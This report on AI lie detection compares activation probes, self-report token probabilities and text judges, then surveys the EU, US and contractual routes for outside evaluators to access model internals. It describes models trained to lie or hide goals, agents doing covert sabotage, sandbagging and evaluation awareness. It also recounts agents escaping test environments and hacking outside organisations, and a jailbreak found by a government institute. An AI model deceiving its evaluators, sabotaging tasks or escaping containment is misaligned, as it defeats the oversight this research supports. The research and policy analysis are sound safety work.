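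Even there, asking unrelated questions, which doesn't require access to activations, worked about as well as the Apollo probe. Both methods scored 0.84 on Llama 3.3 70B. On the larger Gemma 3 model, the questions scored 0.78 and the probe 0.81. On the smaller one, the questions scored 0.79 and the probe 0.74.

### Token probabilities as a substitute

Newer results narrow the gap between activations and token probabilities on trained liars as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts and tested them on eight model organisms, seven of them from the UK institute's study. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. Activations can therefore support better lie detection than the weak scores in "Did you lie?" suggested.

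The same experiment included a much simpler detector, which the researchers call the self-report logit. After the suspected lie comes the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and the detector compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s = \ln p(\text{No}) - \ln p(\text{Yes})$$

A lying model will usually still answer "Yes", but perhaps with less certainty. The score is the natural log of the probability of "No" divided by the probability of "Yes". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 and "No" 0.20 after a lie, the score is −1.39. If the probabilities after an honest reply are 0.99 and 0.01, the score is −4.60. Someone who could see only the word "Yes" could not tell the two cases apart.

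Over the eight organisms, this score had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most elaborate probe. An outside evaluator with token probabilities would thus have lost nothing on a typical organism. In "Did you lie?", the detector that used token probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.62 on trained liars. The two studies differ in other ways, but this detector likely did better partly because it uses questions about the lie itself rather than about unrelated matters.

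Activations did have an advantage in a related task. Hollinsworth and colleagues also had models carry out hidden sabotage while working as coding agents, and asked them after each step whether they had done anything the user did not request. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each of the three largest models flagged more of the sabotage than the self-report logit or the text monitors did. On Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps than Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that read the transcript without the agent's reasoning. Most of this difference was not visible in AUROC, where the best scores on one of the two benchmarks were 0.987 for probes and 0.977 for text monitors. An evaluator who needs few false alarms should therefore compare detectors at the intended threshold, and not by AUROC alone.

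The probes also missed some lies. One organism steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company, but only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. Probes caught its denials almost perfectly in enterprise conversations. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, they caught only 2% of its denials at a 2% false positive rate. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal. If so, a goal can be detected in activations only while it is active, and an evaluator with full access would still have to find a prompt that activates it.

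### Asking the model about its own replies

An outsider with no special access can show a model one of its own conversations and ask whether the assistant lied. This works better than one might expect. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried it on Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they have the knowledge. Nobody had trained them to lie for experiments, which makes them more natural test subjects than model organisms.

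The researchers used 90 such questions. When they presented a reply as the work of another model and asked the censored model to assess it, its assessments were nearly as accurate as those of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. Linear probes were less accurate than these assessments on the larger of the two Qwen3 models and about as accurate on the smaller one. When asked directly whether its own last reply contained false statements, however, the smaller model answered yes more often after truthful replies than after false ones.

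Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found the same pattern in a wider range of lies. They collected about 200,000 examples, including factual lies, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, from eight model families. A large model, Qwen3-235B, identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked. For Gemma 3 27B, the figure ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the kind of lie and the prompt. Models of every size did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves. But the researchers used a GPT-5 judge to remove borderline cases, so the remaining lies may be easier than average to spot in text.

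In the same study, fine-tuning a detector raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but on other kinds it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than prompting alone. An evaluator who gets permission to fine-tune a closed model shouldn't expect fine-tuning to replace a probe.

### How far a text-only judge can go

The fullest comparison of text-only and white-box detectors comes from Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 contest that the research group Cadenza Labs ran with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service for research on model internals. Nineteen teams tried to detect lies told by versions of three open-weight models, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In the black-box track, detectors could read the conversation, question the model being tested and use a weaker model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. In the white-box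 track, they could also use the tested model's activations and token probabilities.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that led both tracks until the last day, published an account of its methods. Its text-only detector works in four short steps:

1. The judge answers the user's question itself, without seeing the suspect's reply.
2. The judge rewrites the reply as a numbered list of factual claims, stripped of persona and hedging.
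3. The judge decides whether the reply is honest (A) or deceptive (B), and counts a single confident false claim as deception.
4. It decides again with the two options in the opposite order, which removes any preference for the first one.

This detector had a mean AUROC of 0.926 on the contest's validation data, 0.019 below the 0.945 of the team's white-box entry. The gap in balanced accuracy was larger, with 0.832 for this detector and 0.890 for the white-box entry. The team that won on the final day scored about 0.95 with text only and 0.97 with internals, a gap similar to the 0.019 above.

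These gaps reflect more than the value of activations. The white-box entry added two signals to the text-only detector. For the first, it showed the suspect model its own conversation, asked whether the reply was accurate and honest, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This required token probabilities but no activations. The second was a linear probe, which the detector used only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claim to check. Much of the 0.019 gap may therefore have come from the first signal, which a grey-box evaluator could also use.

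Activation probes by themselves did badly. The organisers supplied three as baselines, and the best averaged 0.644, while their simple text judge averaged 0.758. EleutherAI trained more than ten of its own and later tested five of them on 28 kinds of deception. Each did very well on at least one kind, but on at least one other it reliably rated honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

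The team's next test showed a limit to the text judges' success. They paired 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly, and 60 that it always got wrong, with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the rest, so its wording can't help a judge distinguish them. Three judge models still told the two groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76.

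The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect's. Qwen 3.5 9B's ability to answer a question predicted Gemma's, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When the team compared only questions on which the judge's knowledge was the same, the judges' ability to spot the lies was indistinguishable from chance. Language models learn from much the same text, so they tend to know the same trivia. This shortcut fails when the suspect knows something the judge does not, such as a goal it acquired in its own training or a fact that a weaker judge hasn't learned.

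Text detectors trained on examples can also learn to detect which model wrote a text instead of whether the text is deceptive. This happened in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, where Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers on numerical summaries of text to catch models that underperformed on purpose. The classifiers caught 89% of the deceptive text when the test mixed several models, but 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model. An outsider who trains a text detector on open-weight models and uses it on a closed one should first test it on honest and deceptive text from a single model.

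### From open-weight models to closed ones

The other fallback is to study a model that anyone can download. EleutherAI thinks open-weight models have only recently become powerful enough for it to make sense to ask whether they are being deceptive. Cooney and colleagues point out that most of the earlier evidence on lie detection came from models no more capable than Llama 3.3 70B. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since run their probes on much larger models, including Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, so the objection that this research covers only weak models now applies much less.

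Even equally capable models have different activations, so an excellent probe for Kimi K3 is no use on a closed model. The evaluator can reuse the training conversations, the follow-up question, the range of layers to search and the method for setting the threshold, but someone would have to retrain the probe on the closed model's activations.

A method that works well on one model may not work as well on another. In "Did you lie?", Cooney and colleagues used the same recipes on every model. The did-you-lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B but 0.68 on Gemma 4 31B, where the Apollo probe scored 0.95. On Kimi K2.6, the most capable of the 31 models, the two probes scored 0.73 and 0.84. An evaluator who had tested only Gemma would have picked the Apollo probe by a wide margin, while one who had tested only Qwen 3.6 27B would have picked the did-you-lie probe. The only closed-model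 result the study cites, from Anthropic's researchers, is that Apollo-style probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that trained probes moved between two very small models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, worked reasonably well on most datasets but failed on computer code and on telling languages apart. Retraining the probes on the second model restored full performance.

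*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports that a probe trained on one model family detected lies in two others with a mean AUROC of 0.933. Because the coordinates of raw activations mean different things in different models, Nyoma describes each activation by its similarity to other activations of the same model, which makes the descriptions comparable across models. The mean fell to 0.821 when the way of eliciting the lies changed along with the model. The instruct models in the study had at most 7 billion parameters. Most of the lies came from a single roleplay prompt, and Nyoma warns that a probe may have learned to recognise that prompt rather than deception.

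Even if this approach worked on frontier models, an outside evaluator would still need access, because the probe must read the target model's activations. But an evaluator with a finished probe could request fewer activations. They would need them only for some reference texts, ordinary replies used to set the threshold, and the conversations under test, rather than for thousands of labelled training transcripts.

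Experiments on open-weight models are the best evidence an outsider can bring to a negotiation over access. Someone who shows that a probe outperforms a strong text judge on ten open-weight models has a good reason to ask for activations from a closed model, although the experiments can't show whether that model is lying.

### Is the gain worth the cost of access?

On one reading of this evidence, internals provide something that text cannot. The clearest example is the FAR.AI probe, which distinguished two model organisms that gave identical denials. The text judges in Aletheia's Quest relied on knowing what the suspect knew, and this dependence will matter more as models learn things their judges don't. The reasoning that judges find useful may also become a less faithful record of what models are doing. On this view, it makes sense to set up access now, while the detectors are still improving.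 Over four months in 2026, probes went from near-useless to good on the same family of trained liars.

On the opposing view, the measured gain is too small to justify asking developers to expose their models. Good text judges come within about 0.02 AUROC of detectors that also use internals. Probes fail on kinds of lies they weren't trained on, sometimes by labeling lies as honest and honest answers as lies. For the models that were trained to lie and whose text was useless for detection, token probabilities worked as well as activations while revealing far less about the model.

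The two readings partly concern different kinds of lies. When a model lies about facts that other models also know, a text judge provides most of the detection, so an evaluator without internals loses little. When a model lies about itself, a text judge can fail completely, and the evaluator needs information beyond the model's answers. On present evidence, the raw chain of thought and token probabilities supply most of that information. An evaluator who can't get activations should insist on both, along with the ability to add a follow-up question and write in the model's answer to it.

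The case for activations then rests on their performance at a strict false positive rate, where probes have beaten the alternatives at catching sabotage, and on their resistance to a model that learns to hide its lies, which is still an open question. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their organisms to evade a detector. Training a model to say "Yes, I was truthful" with complete confidence might remove the signal from its token probabilities while its activations still differed between lies and honest replies, or it might erase both signals. Anyone with an open-weight model could test this by training a lying model against the self-report logit and then checking whether a probe still catches it.

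## Finding a legal or contractual right to internals

Few outside evaluators have a legal or contractual right to a model's internals. The European Commission can demand access for itself. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice promise to give the evaluators they appoint "adequate" access. All other evaluators get only the access a developer agrees to give.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet this duty. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume signatories that follow the Code are complying with the Act, which gives developers a strong incentive to sign.

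Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is the provision that mentions internals. Signatories must give the teams that test a model for systemic risk "adequate access to the model", "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities.) The teams should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

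Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must normally have independent outside evaluators test the model too, and must give them "adequate access, information, time, and other resources (pursuant to Appendix 3.4)". Appendix 3.5 itself does not mention activations, so an outside evaluator's claim to them depends on the reference to Appendix 3.4.

Readers of the Code differ on what those words require. Apollo Research describes the list in Appendix 3.4 as defining adequate access for in-house evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reads the two appendices together and so treats outside evaluators as entitled to the same access. The institute's reading fits the text better, because the cross-reference would otherwise have little effect. Appendix 3.4 itself also allows for outside evaluators, since it lets a signatory rely on their word that they have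 enough staff.

Even on this reading, a signatory has a lot of room to refuse. The Code's glossary does not define "adequate", and it defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best available. If no developer gives outsiders activations, one that withholds them is still following best practice.

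The state of the art is a higher standard, which the glossary places at the forefront of research. In their January paper on access levels, Charnock and colleagues put white-box access higher still, in the "more innovative" category. Apollo Research wants activations to count as state of the art when evaluators test for loss of control, and has asked for official guidelines that define the term.

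An evaluator who wants to run a lie detector can base an argument for access on other parts of the Code. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and the Code lists deception among its possible causes. Appendix 3.2 requires techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. Developers already use activations for a closely related purpose, detecting when a model is aware of being tested. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview stated this awareness at a rate of 0.8%, while probes and a tool that turns activations into text found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. If the developer needs activations to detect unspoken awareness, an outside evaluator probably does too.

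The developer could reply that access to internals isn't "necessary", because text judges and token probabilities often catch about as many lies as probes do, as the previous section showed. Under Appendix 3.4, signatories are also to take into account the security risks of deeper access and adopt suitable protections for the evaluation. A developer could cite those risks as a reason to offer less access, and an evaluator could respond by citing the protections requirement and asking for the same access in a more secure setting.

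Only an evaluator whom the signatory appoints can use these appendices. The signatory does not have to appoint anyone if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. A rejected or dissatisfied evaluator has no right of appeal under the appendices and can at most bring the matter to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

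The Code does give an appointed evaluator some useful terms. It treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, about four times as long as Apollo Research and the UK institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Signatories also may not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without permission, which matters for lie detection because a developer who kept the test conversations could train the next model to pass the tests.

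For models already on the market, Measure 3.5 of the Code (not to be confused with Appendix 3.5) requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The measure does not mention activations or token probabilities. Signatories must publish their selection criteria, so evaluators can apply for access. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who plan to use a text judge may find Measure 3.5 more useful than the appendices, since the judge needs only the text and the chain of thought.

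### The Commission's power to evaluate models

The Commission does not have to rely on the Code. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself, whether or not the developer has signed anything. As the text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards.
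2. After consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states, the AI Office may open an evaluation on either of two grounds. It may check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if formal requests for information have not settled the question. Or it may investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
3. The Commission requests access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.) The request must give its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.
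4. The Commission's staff carry out the evaluation, or independent experts do so on its behalf.

The phrase "further appropriate technical means" leaves open whether the Commission can look inside the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, largely settles this. The Commission may request access to the weights, the source code, and the hosting infrastructure, as well as "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". It may also request "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

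The regulation does not use the word "activations", but activations are the state of a model while it processes a conversation. The right to inspect that state should therefore cover reading activations for a probe, and the right to modify it should cover steering. The Commission could also ask for the weights, which would let it compute the activations itself and even build a natural language autoencoder.

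Two further rules would help evaluators run a detector. The developer may not impose technical or other limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, so it could not comply by offering activations from a single unsuitable layer. The Commission may also order the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

Outside evaluators can benefit from this power only if the Commission appoints them. It can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or from the scientific panel. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against the most experienced evaluators. Apollo Research, for example, has worked with all the frontier AI companies on tests before release. The regulation does not automatically exclude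 such groups.

Appointed experts must also keep business secrets confidential. The Commission could therefore learn that a probe flagged a model's answers without other researchers seeing the data or hearing of the result.

If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and the start date of these powers as 2 August 2026. The developer has at least 21 days to respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings and can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

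There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 92 to access a model. So far it has asked for documents and explanations. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. The Commission later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, quotes the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the requests cover security, "external evaluation" and monitoring of how models are used.

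On 6 December 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January. If the replies are insufficient, the Commission will have met the condition for a compliance evaluation. The companies may have a defence, though, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during testing.

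Staffing may limit the power more than the law does, because someone still has to write the conversations, label the lies and train the probe. In a 2025 statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and change how it recruits technical staff. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler.

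### State and federal law in the United States

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to test a model or read its activations. Apollo Research names both among the laws whose aims could suffer if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. That possibility is a good reason for lawmakers to care about internals.

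Illinois's SB 315 goes further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of its provisions. One requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The other requires them to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that part of the law.

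The auditor's job is therefore to check compliance, which may not involve testing the model. An auditor could confirm that a developer published a framework, and even followed it, by reading documents and interviewing staff. Internals would become relevant if the framework contained a claim about them. If a developer writes in its framework that it runs a deception probe on every new model before release, for example, an auditor would have good reason to ask for the probe's results, and perhaps to rerun it. If the framework includes only text-based tests, the auditor has little reason to ask for activations. Anyone who wants the Illinois audit to cover internals should therefore watch what developers write in their frameworks.

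Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) surveyed the main proposals in Congress in April, when they were still bills or drafts. Representative Jay Obernolte was close to releasing a broad AI bill that would override state laws. Representative Sam Liccardo declined to co-sponsor it because it lacked requirements to make companies compete on safety. Senator Marsha Blackburn planned to push a separate bill in the autumn. A federal override could weaken outside scrutiny if it cancelled the Illinois audit without replacing it.

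The federal government also has leverage as a customer. Apollo Research suggests that the government could write standards for evaluator access into its purchasing rules for high-stakes uses of AI, and points to two sections of the 2026 defence authorisation act as a possible basis. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that governments require audits of the AI they buy. A buyer can explicitly require access to activations in the contract and buy from another supplier if the developer refuses. This works only if the developer wants the sale and the government has another supplier.

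### Agreements with government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and neither is a regulator. In its first year, AISI focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best available, so these agreements matter most for the models that other outsiders find hardest to examine.

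Little is public about white-box access under the two institutes' agreements. Developers' published accounts of outside testing mostly describe API access, sometimes to versions with safeguards removed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues, whose review included the UK institute, knew of no white-box tests of closed models by outsiders. Some agreements may allow such tests privately, but neither institute's published record contains a precedent for access to activations that an evaluator could cite.

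A company can release a model before a voluntary tester has finished testing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer reported that the UK institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version before its release. The institute would face the same limit if it requested activations, which were not at issue in this dispute. It can ask, publish what it found and decline to vouch for the rest, but the company decides what to provide and when to release.

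### Access parity

Most outside evaluators work under a private contract, which can name any internals the two sides agree on. The contract can start from AEF-1, a published standard that Charnock and colleagues describe, which calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator can make this requirement definite by naming the characteristic in the contract. For example, assessing "whether the model's activations distinguish its lies from its honest answers" requires access to activations, while assessing "whether the model is honest" may not.

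Access parity is a more ambitious rule that gives outside evaluators the same kinds of access as the developer's own. In the version from Apollo Research and AVERI, outside evaluators must get the functional equivalent of any access the company's internal evaluators relied on. The company can refuse only if it shows that the access is unnecessary, or that an alternative would let outsiders test for loss of control equally well. At present, evaluators usually have to explain why they need activations, so this rule would shift the burden of proof to the company.

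The parity rule entitles outsiders only to the kinds of test the company's own evaluators ran, so they cannot use it to request a probe if the company tested only text. A developer could even avoid white-box tests so that outsiders couldn't ask to run them. Apollo Research and AVERI partly close this gap with a separate rule that evaluators should get activations by default wherever there is reason to suspect that a model is underperforming on purpose or recognises tests, even if it rarely mentions tests in its reasoning. Judging by the evidence from Claude Mythos Preview, most frontier models would probably meet that condition.

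In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues base the standard on employees' access instead of on methods. They want evaluators who work inside a company to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Such employees can presumably read activations whether or not anyone did so for a particular release, so a company could less easily avoid this standard. The paper also recommends giving evaluators anything else they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised employee-like access. The EU's implementing regulation uses the same benchmark, which is enforceable only under that regulation.

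Both versions depend on the evaluator knowing what access insiders have. Developers publish some of their methods, but an evaluator can't assume they publish all of them. A contract based on parity should therefore require the developer to disclose which of the model's internals its staff used, including in unpublished tests.

### Developers' objections

Developers have reasons to resist giving access, including the protection of trade secrets. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Activations also reveal the model's width, which is the length of the list of activations at each layer. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Others propose a waiting period before an evaluator can work for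 a competitor. For a linear probe, the developer can also hide the width by compressing the activations before sharing them, as Goyal and colleagues did. Returning only the probe's score reveals even less, but the evaluator then has to trust the developer's calculation.

The strength of the security objection depends heavily on the kind of access. A version of the model without safeguards could help a malicious evaluator plan a cyberattack, and a stolen copy of the weights would seriously harm the developer. Activations from one layer, recorded on conversations about trivia or hidden goals, pose much less danger. The precautions usually proposed are temporary accounts, records of everything the evaluator does, background checks and supervised rooms. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries use such measures routinely. The Code already calls for background checks on contractors who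 might be able to read or alter unreleased weights. A developer who refuses to share activations on security grounds should have to explain why these measures are not enough for activations in particular.

Developers may also fear what an evaluator will find. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an assessment could create legal or reputational risk by uncovering improprieties. They propose agreeing in advance on how the evaluator will publish, what the company may redact and what happens if a court demands the records. The company could remove sensitive details, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. These procedures protect a company from careless disclosure, but they can't protect it from an accurate report that its model lies without making the assessment worthless.

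There are also practical problems. Engineers have to set up the access, someone has to supervise it, and a long evaluation can interfere with a release date. Standard contracts would reduce the legal work, and a single contact person at the company would save everyone else some time. Charnock and colleagues add that companies often volunteer for outside assessments, which they take as a sign that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. This is weak evidence that companies would find white-box tests worthwhile, because they have mostly volunteered for short tests without access to internals.

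The replies are least convincing on evaluator capacity. Few groups can train a probe on a frontier model and interpret the result, and the Code lets a signatory go ahead without an outside evaluator if it can't find a qualified one. The Code's indicative qualifications, such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience in the field, do not guarantee experience with activations. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation for auditors, and partnerships between organisations that each lack some of the skills. Both would take time to set up. Meanwhile, the shortage is a reason for developers to start with a few capable groups, and does not justify refusing them.

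### The grounds compared

| Ground | Who can use it | Are internals named? | How a refusal is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Outside evaluators appointed by a signatory | Yes: activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate" | The developer decides, and the AI Office can question whether it is complying with the Act |
| EU Code, Measure 3.5 | Independent evaluators selected by a signatory, for models on the market | No, only the chain of thought and versions with fewer safeguards | As above |
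| AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Weights and "system state", but not activations by name | The Commission can impose a fine, which the developer can challenge in court |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No outside evaluator | No | There is no right of access to refuse |
| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor that the developer hires each year | Not in the audit requirement | The audit requirement does not say |
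| Agreements with the UK institute and CAISI | The institute concerned | Not in anything published | The developer decides, and the institute can report what it could not test |
| Private contract or government purchase | The evaluator or buyer who signs it | If the two sides write them in | Under the terms of the contract |
| Access parity (proposed) | Outside evaluators of frontier models | Yes: activations by default where a model may recognise tests or underperform | The developer must justify the refusal, but no one can overrule it |

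## Working inside the developer's systems

Developers are especially reluctant to let a model's internals leave their servers. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work within the developer's systems, usually on its premises, and take away only their findings. In principle, they could record activations and train a probe there without exporting either. The assessments announced so far have mostly dealt with how models behave and whether anyone would notice misbehaviour. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November 2026, but according to the published descriptions, only the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

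### How an embedded assessment works

Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing, as Charnock and colleagues point out in their September 2026 paper. AI evaluators have typically worked remotely, sending prompts to a model through an interface. Working on site also lets them use the developer's infrastructure, read internal documents such as incident reports, and question staff.

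In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab published the terms of its own visit, which work like this:

1. The two sides agree on what the visitors will assess and which models and records they may use.
2. The developer approves the visitors. OpenAI reviews each person and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
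3. The developer provides devices, workspace and computing power. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI.
4. The visitors can ask for more access as they go. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.
5. The visitors show the developer their report before releasing it, and the developer can request redactions.

This arrangement weakens the security objection to sharing internals. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators on site can use sensitive systems under physical controls that no remote assessment could match. But visitors are also more likely to come across secrets unrelated to their work, so Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping them away from unrelated operations and limiting what they carry off site. The limit on what they carry off site would hardly hinder a lie-detection team, which needs activations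 only while fitting and running the probe.

Embedded evaluators can also start testing earlier. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the year's best-known incident, in which OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident happened much earlier in development. A model might also do serious harm inside the company before release. The extent of that harm depends partly on the company's own monitoring, which outsiders can't see if they only have access to the model through an interface.

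### METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, according to Charnock and colleagues. One person with good access can therefore find useful vulnerabilities in a monitor in under a month. Showing that a lie detector works is a different task because it requires many labelled examples.

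At about the same time, METR ran a broader exercise with several developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Outsiders could therefore read the chains of thought of unreleased models, the type of additional access that helps a text judge most. But a company has more control over what is published when it must approve each disclosure than when it can only request redactions.

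The second embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face incident. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, spent six days on site at OpenAI to investigate what the agents had done. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

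Those limits would have ruled out a white-box lie detector. A team that can't run the model can't compute its activations, so it could use a probe only if the developer had saved the activations at the time of the incident. Logs of what an agent wrote and did are not enough. Without saved activations, a developer that wants outsiders to check whether an agent was lying during an incident would have to keep the exact version of the model and let investigators replay the conversations through it.

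### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators and called them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

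The terms "embedded" and "employee-like" have no settled meaning, so evaluators proposed one in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Altman's pledge. Its signatories, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, want evaluators to have access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data. They also want private conversations with staff, protection from retaliation, and several evaluation organisations at each company.

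For a lie-detection team, it matters which employees' access a developer pledges to match. The letter's signatories chose employees who assess risks, and at some companies those employees may test only text. Matching their access could then leave out the model internals that a probe reads. Matching the access of senior alignment researchers, the alternative that Charnock and colleagues allow, would be safer.

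The signatories also say that an embedded organisation should have no other significant business with the company and should accept no payment that depends on its findings. It should be able to speak directly to the board. It should also be free to publish its findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, which may protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

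The letter gives AEF-1, the published standard whose access clause is quoted in the previous section, as an example of how to turn such conditions into standard terms. Early adopters of AEF-1 include METR and Transluce. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, so readers of its report will see where those conditions fell short of the standard. AEF-1 is therefore useful even when a company has not agreed to meet all of it.

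OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. Among other things, they would examine whether its training methods reward deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. For tests of its safeguards, OpenAI proposes "grey-box access", a term that some people use to include access to activations and others don't.

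Anthropic's pledge was the stronger of the two in one respect, because Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement. In November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) still described the programme as one Anthropic had said it would set up. Outsiders have meanwhile continued to scrutinise the company in other ways. METR has reviewed its risk report, and NPR points to a recent METR report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development. An evaluator who hopes to run a probe at Anthropic should ask whether the ongoing arrangement will include access to activations, since Anthropic's own staff already use them to look for unspoken evaluation awareness.

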